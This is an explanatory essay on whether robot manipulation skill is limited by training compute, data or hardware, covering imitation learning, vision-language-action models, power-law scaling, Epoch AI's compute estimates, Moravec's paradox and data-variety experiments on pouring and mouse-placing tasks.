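# Robot learning scaling laws: does dexterous skill need more compute or more data?

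## How do robots learn to handle objects, and what does a scaling law measure?

Robot learning is the study of machines that learn their control programs from data instead of using rules an engineer wrote. Its hardest branch is manipulation, which means handling objects with a gripper or hand, such as by picking them up, turning, folding or inserting them. Factory robots have long done narrow versions of this by repeating fixed motions on parts that always arrive in the same place. Dexterity is the ability to handle objects when the object, its position and the room vary, and when the outcome depends on small corrections during contact. Robots are still much worse at this than AI systems are at writing, programming or proving theorems. Perhaps dexterity needs far more training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model) than reasoning does. Or perhaps robots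 lack examples to learn from, or good enough hands and sensors, neither of which more compute would directly provide. Some forecasts of automation are based on how much training compute each kind of work requires, and they will be wrong about manual work if compute is not what is scarce.

### From a recording to a policy

In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to plug in a phone charger. The right arm picks up the charger and passes it to the left arm, which lines the plug up with a socket in a power strip, pushes it in and lets go. A person first did the task by steering both arms remotely, which is called teleoperation. A computer recorded the images from three cameras (one above the table and one on each wrist), the position of the arms and the movements the person commanded. Each recording is called a demonstration. The team made 171 demonstrations of the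 full task and 132 shorter ones of the insertion alone, about half a million frames in total, and held 26 recordings back from training as a check.

The trained program, called a policy, takes in the current camera images, a written instruction and the position of the arms. It outputs an action chunk, which is a short run of movement commands, 16 in this case. The robot carries these out, the policy takes in new images, and the cycle repeats until the plug is in or the attempt fails.

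Training uses imitation learning, also called behaviour cloning. The computer picks a moment from a demonstration, runs the policy on the images from that moment, and measures how far the policy's output is from what the person did. It then adjusts the policy's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to shrink the gap a little, and repeats this for 40,000 steps. The procedure measures only how closely the policy matches the person's movements at each moment, not whether the plug went in, and this causes much of the trouble with measuring progress in robotics.

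*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares teleoperation, which requires a robot for every hour of recording, with two alternatives. Video of people at work is abundant, but it doesn't record movement commands, and a human hand differs from a gripper. Handheld grippers, the second alternative, avoid both problems. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes one, usually known as UMI, which combines a 3D-printed gripper, a trigger and a wide-angle camera for about $370 in parts. A person carries it into a kitchen or an office and does the task with it. Software then reconstructs the gripper's path from the video and the camera's built-in motion sensor, and reads the opening of the fingers from printed markers. The tool has no sensors besides those in the camera. Someone using it to plug in a charger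 feels the plug catch on the rim of the socket, but the recording shows only the picture, including any bending of the soft fingers that indicates force.

### How a policy produces a movement

A person may bring the plug to the socket from the left in one demonstration and from the right in the next. A policy that simply minimised its average distance from the recordings would tend towards a path down the middle, which nobody took and which may run into the power strip. Diffusion and flow matching are two closely related ways round this. In the flow matching that Yu and colleagues use, the computer takes a recorded chunk, draws random noise of the same size, and blends the two:

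blend = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × recorded movement

Here τ is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives the blend, τ and the robot's current observation, and must output the direction from the noise to the recording, which is the recorded movement minus the noise. If the chunk were a single number, with a recorded movement of 2 mm, noise of −1 and τ of 0.5, the blend would be 0.5 and the correct output would be 3. On the robot there is no recording, so the policy starts from fresh noise and follows its predicted direction in a few steps. Starting from −1, four steps of 0.75 (a quarter of 3) reach 2. Depending on the noise, the policy can end at the left-hand approach or the right-hand one, and after good training it seldom ends in between. Diffusion uses the same idea, except that the network usually predicts the noise.

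Most recent policies learn to see from other data as well as robot demonstrations. A vision-language-action model (VLA) joins two networks, a backbone and an action generator. The backbone is a vision-language model already trained on images and text, much of it from the web. It turns the camera images and the instruction into internal features, long lists of numbers that encode what is where. The action generator, often called the action expert or action head, uses those features and the arm position to produce the chunk. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes an influential version of this design, with a backbone of 3 billion parameters and an action expert of 300 million. Each chunk holds 50 movements, and the robot can execute up to 50 a second, so one chunk covers about a second of motion. A later model in the same line, *π∗0.6* (2025),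 has an action expert of 860 million parameters and keeps web images and text in its training data alongside the robot data. The charger robot has a far larger backbone, with 552 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues froze it, so the demonstrations changed only the action generator.

"Pretraining" can therefore mean two things. The backbone is first pretrained on web data, without any robot data. Robot pretraining follows, using broad data from many tasks and often many robots, and post-training then adapts the result to a particular robot or task. Black and colleagues pretrained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, then post-trained on 5 hours for a simple task and 100 or more for a complex one. They argue that a policy needs both stages. Polished demonstrations rarely contain mistakes, so a policy trained only on them gets few examples of recovery, while broader, messier data teach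 recovery but not fluency. Xiaomi Robotics' *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* pretrains on over 100,000 hours of data from handheld grippers instead of robots, then post-trains on over 10,000 hours of robot data to transfer the skill to real arms and teach the policy to follow commands in everyday language.

### Power laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts error or success from the amount of data, the size of the model or the compute. Most are power laws, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always divides the error by a fixed factor. For example, if a policy's error is 0.40 with 100 demonstrations and falls as one over the square root of their number, it will be 0.20 with 400 demonstrations, 0.10 with 1,600 and 0.05 with 6,400. Each halving requires four times as much data. On a chart with logarithmic axes, these points lie on a straight line whose slope is the exponent, here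 −0.5. If the exponent were −0.25, each halving would require sixteen times as much data, and reducing the error from 0.40 to 0.05 would take 409,600 demonstrations instead of 6,400.

Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that the error of language models follows such lines, and Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted over 400 models with a formula that separates model size from data:

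L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the prediction error, or loss. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and A, B, a and b are fitted constants. The model term, A/N^a, is the error due to the network's limited size, and the data term, B/D^b, is the error due to limited training data. E is the floor, the error that would remain with a network of unlimited size and unlimited data. For text, the floor reflects the unpredictability of language. For demonstrations, it would include a person's arbitrary choice between left and right and anything that guided the person's hand but wasn't recorded by a sensor.

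As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, or 6 × N × D for N parameters and D tokens. A token is one slot in the sequence the network processes, such as a piece of a word, a patch of an image or one movement in a chunk. A model the size of π0 would use about 2 × 10^19 operations to process a billion tokens in training. The rule assumes that training updates every parameter. It would badly overstate the compute used to train the charger policy, because Yu and colleagues computed the frozen backbone's features once and reused them, and that backbone activates only a fraction of its parameters for each token.

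The formula gives "limited by compute" and "limited by data" a definite meaning. Suppose a hypothetical policy has a floor of 0.10, a model term of 0.02 and a data term of 0.20, for a total error of 0.32, and both exponents are 0.5. Making the network four times as large halves the model term and lowers the error to 0.31. Using four times as much data halves the data term and lowers the error to 0.22. Both changes quadruple the operations, but the second also requires four times as many recordings, which extra chips can't provide. If no more recordings are available, this policy is limited by data, because the data term makes up most of the error. A policy is limited by compute if using more operations on the existing recordings, through a bigger network or a longer training run, would remove a large part of the error.

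The distinction hardly arose for language models in that work, because Hoffmann and colleagues had more text than any of their runs used and could always use extra compute to increase D. Robot policies train on the same recordings repeatedly. Lin and colleagues made 75 passes through their largest dataset and 800 through their smallest. Repeats use more compute without adding new situations, so for robots D has to count distinct recordings. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, shows the difference with a low-cost arm that picks up a ball and drops it in a basket. With 12 demonstrations, training ten times longer cut the error on unseen recordings by at most 4% for every policy type in the comparison. Going from 12 to 200 demonstrations cut it by 31 to 40%. But at 200 demonstrations, the longer run cut the error of one type, Diffusion Policy, by 29%, so extra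 compute helped that policy more when it had more data.

The constants in language scaling laws can't be assumed to hold for robots. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* reports the same kind of power law in imitation learning, but its coefficients depend heavily on the task, the architecture and how the data are split into tokens. Long extrapolations are risky even for text. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Hoffmann formula's predictions became less accurate as the compute gap widened between the models used to fit it and the models being predicted.

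### Prediction error and success

Researchers measure a policy in two ways. Action prediction error is the average difference between the movements a policy predicts and those recorded in demonstrations held back from training. Success rate is the share of real trials in which the robot completes the whole task. Scaling laws for language models concern prediction error, but employers and people who forecast automation care about success rate.

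Policies with nearly equal prediction errors can succeed at different rates on the robot. Yu and colleagues trained a second charger policy on the same demonstrations, with a backbone of 2 billion parameters instead of 552 billion. The errors on held-back recordings were nearly the same, 0.0095 for the small backbone and 0.0094 for the large one. But on the robot, with the charger near its usual starting place, the small one succeeded in 4 of 10 trials and the large one in 9 of 10. With so few trials, equally good policies would show a gap that wide about 6% of the time, according to an exact test.

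Part of the reason is that errors compound. On held-back recordings, the policy always starts from a situation that a person reached, but on the robot it starts from wherever its own last movement ended. If that movement leaves a plug two millimetres off, the view differs slightly from every demonstration, and the next movement is likely to be worse.

Averaging error over a whole recording also gives too little weight to the moments that matter most. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a gripper moving a bottle. Carrying the bottle takes up much of the recording, and the gripper can move higher or lower without harm, but every such deviation counts as error. The grasp is brief, and small errors can make it fail. They scored 27 policies in simulation. Ordinary error had a rank correlation of −0.61 with success (−1 would be perfect), while error over only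 the critical stretches reached −0.87. Five of the policies differed only in how much of the training data they had used, and ordinary error ranked these almost backwards, at +0.90, which is a problem for anyone fitting a data scaling law. Insertion seems no easier to predict. In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026), the best validation loss had essentially no correlation (+0.08) with how often a policy inserted an object it had already picked up.

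Prediction error on held-back demonstrations cannot reveal some failures. In Cowling's 930 trials, the policy with the lowest prediction error succeeded in 3 of its 110, and in 96% of them the arm never left its resting position. The demonstrations began with a short pause before the person moved, and the correct prediction during a pause is to stay still, so a policy that never moves scores well there. After Cowling cut the pauses from the training data, success rose from 2 trials in 40 to 34 in 70, although the error scores were slightly worse. Training loss can also mislead for diffusion and flow-matching policies, because it measures how well the policy corrects noisy movements rather than how accurate the final movement is. On held-back recordings, that loss rose two- to fivefold during training while the error of the final movements stayed level or fell.

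Prediction error can still be useful. Among the trials in which the arm did start, error tracked success well for one of Cowling's policy types, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Lin and colleagues found a mismatch between error and success in some experiments but not in others. Xiaomi Robotics found that models with lower error after pretraining also succeeded more often on real robots after post-training. Error may be a more reliable guide to success when the policies share one design and differ only in scale. Falling error is evidence that a policy imitates better, but measuring how much this improves success requires robot trials.

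Those trials are slow because someone has to put the charger back, watch the attempt and judge it, and a successful charger run alone took about two minutes. Lin and colleagues tested 21 policies in 8 unfamiliar places with 5 trials each, or 840 trials for one experiment on one task. Their whole study needed more than 15,000. They ran the policies in shuffled order from matching starting positions, and they warn against comparing scores across batches because the rooms and the placement of objects change in between. Almost all studies therefore use small samples. Cowling notes that ten trials leave a success rate uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. That is one standard error, so the usual 95% range is about twice as wide. Reducing the standard error to 1.5 percentage points takes about a thousand trials for each point on a scaling curve, which is 50 hours of somebody's time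 at three minutes per trial.

### Three explanations of the lag

The three candidate explanations line up roughly with the three parts of the formula, and each implies something that the other two do not.

If robots are limited by compute, a larger network or a longer training run should improve the same robot's performance with the same demonstrations. The charger result seems to fit this, since the policy with the larger backbone succeeded 9 times and the one with the smaller backbone 4 times, with identical robot data. But the backbones also differ in design and pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Yu and colleagues also tested a policy with a much smaller backbone that had already trained on large amounts of robot data. It succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, so earlier robot training helped nearly as much as a larger backbone.

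An experiment can test whether data is the shortage by replacing repeated passes over old recordings with new recordings, while keeping the robot, the network and the number of training operations fixed. If data is the shortage, success should rise, which neither of the rival explanations gives a reason to expect. Xiaomi Robotics argues that data is the shortage because teleoperation is slow, expensive and tied to particular hardware, and the data it produces come mostly from a narrow range of tasks and rooms.

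The hardware explanation is that the robot's body cannot do the job or cannot sense enough to do it. Poor sensing would raise the floor E, since no amount of training recovers a force that nobody recorded. Weak or clumsy hands would not show up in the formula, because a policy could predict every command correctly and still drop the charger. One way to test the hardware is to have a skilled person control the robot using only its camera views. The person has a human brain and a lifetime of practice, so failure at a task they do easily with bare hands suggests that the hardware is at fault, although an awkward control rig could also be the cause. The charger task passes a weaker version of this test, because people completed it through the same arms to make the demonstrations, though an operator standing nearby may see more than the cameras do.

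Easing one shortage can also create another. A robot that gains a sense of touch, for example, has better hardware but starts with almost no recorded data that includes touch.

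## How much compute do robot models use, and why might dexterity need more than reasoning?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the compute behind published AI models, found that the largest manipulation models typically train with about 1% of the compute of the largest models in other fields. Robot developers seem to use far less compute than they could get, which they presumably wouldn't do if compute were what robots lacked. Either more compute would do little for robots at present, or nobody has yet tried the amount that dexterity needs.

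### Epoch AI's count

Epoch AI collected robot models from public lists, its own database and two experts' suggestions, and kept those tested on a real-world manipulation task. It could estimate the training compute of 26. To compare trends in robot models and frontier models, the largest AI models of any kind, it used only models that ranked among the five largest to date in their group when they appeared, which left 14 robot models. For each group, it fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute over time. On 6 August 2025, the frontier line represented 100 times as much compute as the robot line.

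| Robot model in the trend | Date | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| QT-Opt | June 2018 | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation | August 2018 | 2.2 × 10^20 |
| Rubik's cube robot | October 2019 | 8.6 × 10^20 |
| CLIPort | September 2021 | 2.9 × 10^18 |
| Gato | May 2022 | 4.0 × 10^21 |
| Inner Monologue | July 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| PaLM-SayCan | August 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
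| LATTE | September 2022 | 1.1 × 10^22 |
| PaLM-E (12 billion parameters) | March 2023 | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| RT-2 | July 2023 | 5.7 × 10^23 |
| RT-2-X | October 2023 | 6.0 × 10^23 |
| GR00T-N1 | March 2025 | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10^23 |
| Cosmos-Predict1, adapted to robots | June 2025 | 1.4 × 10^24 |

The other 12 models range from 7 × 10^18 to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, with π0 and its successor π0.5 at 6 × 10^22 each. The trend line for robot models rises about 4.5-fold a year and reaches 2.3 × 10^24 in August 2025. Its 90% confidence band extends up to 1.2 × 10^25, so the gap between the robot and frontier trends could be nearer 20-fold. Individual models are further apart. Grok 4, the largest frontier model in the data at 5 × 10^26, used about 350 times as much compute as the largest robot model of 2025 and 8,000 times as much as π0.5.

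These totals depend heavily on what Epoch AI counts. It includes all the compute anyone has used to train parameters that affect the robot's actions. RT-2's total therefore includes the compute used to train the 55-billion-parameter vision-language model it was built on, and two earlier networks used to build that model. Epoch AI excludes compute used to run simulations or generate training data, though for some models this may exceed the compute it counts.

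The rule gives PaLM-SayCan a figure of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for PaLM, the Google language model inside it. PaLM only chose which step came next, while separate, far smaller policies moved the arm. Because PaLM was a frontier model in 2022, counting its compute puts PaLM-SayCan level with the frontier that year. Epoch AI calls PaLM-SayCan the one major outlier, although Inner Monologue also used PaLM and has the same figure. A line through the other 12 models reaches only about 10^24 FLOP in August 2025, which would widen the gap with frontier models to more than 200 times.

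Gemini Robotics, from Google DeepMind, suggests the gap may be smaller. Epoch AI left it out, along with many other models, because it couldn't estimate their compute to within a factor of about 30. Gemini Robotics builds on the frontier model Gemini, so the rule would count all of Gemini's training compute toward it. Epoch AI estimates that an earlier version, Gemini 1.5 Pro, took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a robot model with a backbone that size would cut the gap to about 14 times. Epoch AI searched papers and industry news up to July 2025 and found no convincing evidence of larger robot training runs than those it lists. However, a frontier language model that steers a robot directly would have no gap under this rule.

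So the total mostly reflects which backbone a team picked. The compute used for robot training itself is more relevant here, and Epoch AI could separate it out for 10 of the 26 models. The largest amount was about 10^23 FLOP, for NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5, and some of that went on synthetic and simulated data. Training Grok 4 took 5,000 times as much.

Compute figures for frontier models are also uncertain, because most companies keep them secret. In December 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which states that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply there that "most"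 leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute, and that much recent progress came from better algorithms. Epoch AI had used outside estimates to project about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027.

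Kaplan's statement covers 2026 models, so it doesn't correct the gap for August 2025. But 10^26 is less than half of what the frontier line had reached by then, and only about 40 times the robot line. Some of the best reasoning models may therefore be closer to robot models in compute than the headline figure suggests. If algorithms account for much of the recent progress in reasoning, robots' lag is also weaker evidence that they lack compute.

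### Would rich laboratories have spent more if it helped?

Epoch AI infers that the gap probably reflects limits on how well robot models can use compute, because many of the strongest ones come from laboratories that also train much larger models. Its data support that premise. Of the 11 robot models it lists from 2024 and 2025, seven were made at least partly by Google DeepMind, Meta or NVIDIA, which also have models in the frontier list and so could have used more compute.

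But the same reasoning would have failed for language models in 2019. OpenAI trained GPT-2 that February with about 2 × 10^21 operations, by Epoch AI's estimates. Later that year it finished training OpenAI Five, a program that plays a video game, with 35 times as much. That difference would have suggested that OpenAI had plenty of compute and saw little use for it in language. In May 2020 the company published GPT-3, which took 160 times the compute of GPT-2 and was far more capable. OpenAI's compute budget in 2019 reflected only what its managers expected, because they hadn't yet trained a language model that large.

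Managers also compare robot projects with other uses of the same chips. Chips that are training a robot model can't train a language model at the same time, and a company can sell a language model to millions of people without building any machines. Low spending on robots may mean only that managers expect a lower return than from language models, not that they expect almost none.

A weakness of the comparison with GPT-3 is that the extra text for GPT-3 was already on the web, while nobody has a similar reserve of robot recordings. Epoch AI names scarce data as a key constraint, but it bases this on correspondence with robotics experts and on public commentary, such as a 2024 conference talk that compared one of the largest public robot datasets with GPT-2's training text. The compute figures are consistent with a data shortage but don't prove that it is the constraint.

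If this is right, there is a compute overhang, meaning that the chips to train much larger robot models already exist and something other than compute is missing. The idea predates robot scaling laws. An essay from the Foresight Institute, which used a 2008 personal computer as its yardstick, raised the possibility that the "secret sauce" of AI might arrive when enough processing power was already cheap. Epoch AI applies the idea to robots and suggests that progress could speed up if shortages of data and hardware ease. It also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a 100-fold overhang equals roughly three years of growth, an increase that robot developers could in principle make at once.

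### How soon the recordings run out

The rule of thumb from the previous section, 6 × N × D, gives a rough estimate of how much compute robot data can use. Suppose a team trains a model of 5 billion parameters on 100,000 hours of recordings, with one training example per second. Each example is 600 tokens long, and most of the tokens are patches of camera images. That makes 360 million examples and 216 billion tokens. One pass through the data takes 6 × 5 billion × 216 billion, or about 6.5 × 10^21 operations.

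Fifteen passes would use as much compute as the largest robot-specific effort in Epoch AI's count. Reaching 10^26 FLOP, a level most 2026 Claude models stayed under, would take about 15,000 passes.

| Assumptions | FLOP per pass | Passes to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion parameters, 100,000 hours, one example a second | 6.5 × 10^21 | 15,000 |
| Ten examples a second | 6.5 × 10^22 | 1,500 |
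| 50 billion parameters | 6.5 × 10^22 | 1,500 |
| 1 million hours | 6.5 × 10^22 | 1,500 |
| All three changes | 6.5 × 10^24 | 15 |

Each of the three changes alone would take the same compute, but they aren't equally useful. Taking ten examples a second mostly adds near-copies, because a charger on its way to a socket hardly moves in a tenth of a second. A larger network may learn more from each recording, but only the million hours of recordings would add new situations.

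The same arithmetic suggests that training on robot data accounts for little of the published totals. On these assumptions, one pass through the 10,000 hours of robot data behind π0 takes about 4 × 10^20 operations, less than 1% of the 6 × 10^22 that Epoch AI attributes to the model. Twenty passes would take about a seventh of that total.

Language models offer a rough guide to how much data a large training run can use. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their main model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio they found close to optimal for text. If the same ratio held for robots, a run of 10^26 operations would need about 900 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, or 8.5 million hours of recordings. The ratio may well be wrong for robots, since image patches are not words and the policy only has to predict movements. But the data estimate would have to be 85 times too high for 100,000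 hours to be enough.

Figures from one company, Generalist AI, also support this. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) describes a dataset of 270,000 hours that was growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. The company's training system could take in 6.85 years of recordings per day. At that speed it would get through the whole dataset in four and a half days, and a week's 10,000 new hours in about four hours.

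### Moravec's paradox

Dexterity may still take a lot of compute to learn. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec gave the best-known reason to think so in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement (quoted in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*). Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

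His explanation was evolutionary. The sensory and motor parts of the brain are the product of a billion years of selection, and people sense and move so well that they don't notice how difficult it is. In *The Universal Robot* he wrote that reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he described the parts of the brain that do it as poorly organised. People therefore aren't very good at chess in any absolute sense, so a machine can match them fairly soon.

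Moravec (1998) also quantified the argument in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. By his account, the retina detects edges and motion at a million points about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 10^14 instructions a second. Chess computers reached world-champion level with about a thirtieth of that. Moravec considered this consistent with his estimate because he assumed that even Garry Kasparov can apply only about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess.

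These estimates are of the compute needed to run a skill, not to learn it. In the 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec judged computers to be a million times less powerful than nervous systems and thought the gap could close in ten years. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) estimates that the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^16 operations a second, about the same as a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. By that estimate the gap has closed, but robots are still clumsy, so raw speed was not the only thing they lacked.

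Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, also extends the evolutionary argument to training. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes, while the brain's 100 trillion connections would fill something like 100 terabytes. The genome is therefore too small to specify the connections, so evolution can only have shaped the brain's layout, instincts and way of learning, and each person has to learn the rest. A billion seconds of life, or about 30 years, at the brain's estimated speed comes to between 10^23 and 10^25 operations. That total covers learning to walk, talk and practice a trade, as well as to plug in chargers. The low end equals the compute used by the largest robot-specific effort in Epoch AI's count, and the high end is a tenth of 10^26.

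On this account, people are dexterous because they have very good learning algorithms for it, along with well-suited eyes and hands, and not because they use a lot of compute. A robot with worse algorithms might compensate with more compute, so the paradox gives some support to the compute explanation. But the robot could also compensate with more data, which is how Erdil thinks AI systems became good at language. They read far more text than any person could. Robots don't have that advantage yet. Xiaomi Robotics' pretraining set contains 100,000 hours of data, while a 20-year-old who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for about 117,000 hours.

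Erdil used this argument in December 2024 to predict that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. That order has held so far, but a shortage of robot data would have produced the same order even if the evolutionary explanation were wrong.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* is more sceptical, arguing that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A fair test would sample tasks of every kind and compare how hard each is for people and for machines. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, which are mostly hard for only one of the two. They ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. This selection would create the appearance of a paradox whether or not one exists. The essay also notes that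 computer vision was a standard example of a skill thought to be hard for machines because of its long evolutionary history, until performance jumped around 2012. It attributes the earlier delay to a lack of graphics chips for training, since the main ideas dated from the 1980s. That counts against treating evolutionarily old skills as permanently out of reach, but lack of compute was also a large part of what held back this perceptual skill.

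### A threshold for physical skill, and the limit of real time

Generalist AI, citing Moravec, suggests that physical intelligence may have "a higher activation threshold in terms of compute" than abstract reasoning. Its evidence is that a model of 1 billion parameters stopped improving as the robot data grew, while models of 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Researchers had seen language models stall like this only at around 10 million parameters. However, the two thresholds come from different datasets, and a larger or more varied dataset can stall a larger network whatever the skill. The threshold also requires little training compute. Under the worked example's assumptions, one pass of a 7-billion-parameter model through 270,000 hours of data takes about 2.4 × 10^22 operations, or one four-thousandth of 10^26, which any large laboratory could run. A compute shortage could explain why robots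 still lag only if there were a second, much higher threshold, and nobody has shown that one exists.

One reason nobody has tested much larger models may be that robots have to act in real time. A policy must respond while the object is still roughly where the camera saw it, and small networks respond faster. Michael notes in *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) that robot models often have small backbones, such as π0's or the 7-billion-parameter one in Helix, from the robot maker Figure AI. If response time limits model size (N) and the supply of recordings limits training data (D), training compute (6 × N × D) stays small however much money a laboratory has. Epoch AI's gap would then appear even if a much larger network would be far more dexterous.

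That limit has loosened. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that RT-2 ran on Google's cloud computers and produced only one to three actions a second. It also finds that model size "has not simply fallen" since. The charger policy that Yu and colleagues built on a backbone of 552 billion parameters typically takes 216 milliseconds to produce a chunk of 16 movements, or about 70 movements a second. Michael points out that humanoid robots need corrections hundreds or thousands of times a second to stay upright, but small dedicated controllers already make those, so the large network doesn't have to. The delay still matters during contact. If the plug slips just after the cameras take their pictures, the policy can't begin to correct for it until it has processed the next set, at least a fifth of a second later.

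## What improves when a robot sees more demonstrations, objects and rooms?

Suppose one team records a thousand demonstrations with the same charger on the same kitchen counter, and another records one demonstration in each of a thousand homes, with a different charger every time. The two datasets have about the same number of tokens, so a scaling law that counts only demonstrations and tokens would predict the same result for both. But the second team's policy should work far better in a home it has never seen. If robot data is scarce, developers need to know how much of the benefit of more data comes from the number of demonstrations and how much from their variety.

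*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that controlled scaling studies in robot learning are still rare. The most careful one is by Lin and colleagues, who tested every policy on objects or in places that weren't in its training data, with no further training.

### One task, many objects and places

The experiments began with two tasks. In one, a robot arm picks up a drink bottle, tips it over a mug and puts it down on a red coaster. The cap stays on, so no water comes out. In the other, the arm picks up a computer mouse, sometimes after pushing it straight, and places it on a mouse pad.

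For each task, people with handheld grippers recorded three datasets: 32 objects in one place, one object in 32 places, and 32 places with a different object in each. They made 120 demonstrations per object or place. After the team discarded recordings where the software failed to track the gripper, each dataset had roughly 3,350 to 3,800 demonstrations. Later experiments brought the total to more than 40,000.

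Lin and colleagues trained 21 policies from each dataset, using subsets that varied in the number of objects or places and the number of demonstrations for each object or place. They tested every policy in 40 trials spread over 8 new objects or places. A tester gave up to three points per step. For example, an arm would score 6 out of 9, or 0.67, if it grasped the bottle cleanly (3 points), tipped it just above the rim of the mug (2) and missed the coaster (1).

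The gap between the average score and a perfect 1 shrank roughly as a power law.

| What varied in training | Exponent, pouring | Exponent, mouse | Increase that halves the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, in one place | −0.70 | −0.70 | 2.7 times |
| Places, with one object | −0.84 | −0.47 | 2.3 times (pouring), 4.4 times (mouse) |
| Places and objects together | −0.58 | −0.68 | 3.3 times (pouring), 2.8 times (mouse) |

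Policies trained with one object in one place scored 0.05 on pouring and 0.13 on the mouse task when tested with a new object in a new place. Policies trained with 32 places and objects scored 0.88 and 0.92.

These exponents combine the effects of variety and the number of demonstrations, because each added place also brought more than 100 new demonstrations. The next table uses the published scores to separate the two effects. Its policies were all trained on about 450 demonstrations and differ only in how many places and objects those demonstrations came from.

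| Places, each with its own object | Demonstrations per place | Score, pouring | Score, mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 110 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | about 56 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | about 28 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 32 | about 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Lin and colleagues based the length of training on the total number of demonstrations, so these policies also used about the same compute. Variety alone more than doubled the score on the mouse task. The effect on pouring was smaller and levelled off at 16 places, but each score comes from 40 trials, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

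*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) suggests why variety matters. When each part of a dataset has little variety and the parts differ greatly, policies rely on irrelevant cues that happen to accompany the right movement. For example, if a mug always stands in front of the same blue wall, a policy may learn to steer by the wall.

### Fifty demonstrations per place

Adding demonstrations from the same places raised the score until there were about 50 per place. The score levelled off at about 400 demonstrations with 8 places, 800 with 16 and 1,600 with 32. In a larger dataset, with four objects in each of 16 places, the pouring score was slightly lower with 6,400 demonstrations (0.73) than with 800 (0.78).

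Extra objects in the same place also had a limited effect. With one training place, using four bottles and mugs instead of one raised the pouring score from 0.14 to 0.36, but with 16 places it made no difference. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data in as many places as possible, with a new object and about 50 demonstrations in each.

They tried this recipe on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people recorded the data for both tasks in one afternoon, with 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places. In new places with new objects, the robot folded the towel in 35 of 40 trials and unplugged the charger in 36 of 40. Success on the two original tasks was similar, at 34 and 37 of 40. A 90% success rate in 40 trials is compatible with a true rate from about 76% to 97%. Success was also below average in some places. In one of the eight, the pouring policy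 succeeded in only two of five trials.

The power law also predicts that a near-perfect score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 places, each with its own object, or 37 times as many as the study tried. Lin and colleagues didn't test that prediction, and with only six points per curve, they couldn't estimate a floor, the E in the formula from the first section. If the floor is above 0.01, no number of places would be enough. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) found the same steady but shrinking gains from variety on two other tasks, throwing away rubbish and fetching drinks, with up to 16 objects.

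### Model size and prediction error

Lin and colleagues also varied the size of the network while keeping the pouring data fixed. Their policy has an image encoder, which turns camera pictures into features, and a separate action generator, which produces the robot's movements. Scores rose with the size of the encoder, from 0.66 to 0.81 to 0.90, but a larger action generator brought no consistent gain, with its three sizes scoring 0.88, 0.90 and 0.83 from smallest to largest.

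The encoder result is some evidence for the compute explanation, since the recordings stayed the same, but the encoder had already trained on a large collection of ordinary images. The largest encoder scored 0.03 when it started from random parameters, so size helped little without that earlier data. The encoder also scored zero when the team froze it and trained only the rest of the policy. None of the study's training runs took much compute. The longest used eight A800 chips for 75 hours. Even at the chips' maximum speed, that is about 7 × 10^20 operations, less than 1% of the largest robot-specific effort in Epoch AI's count.

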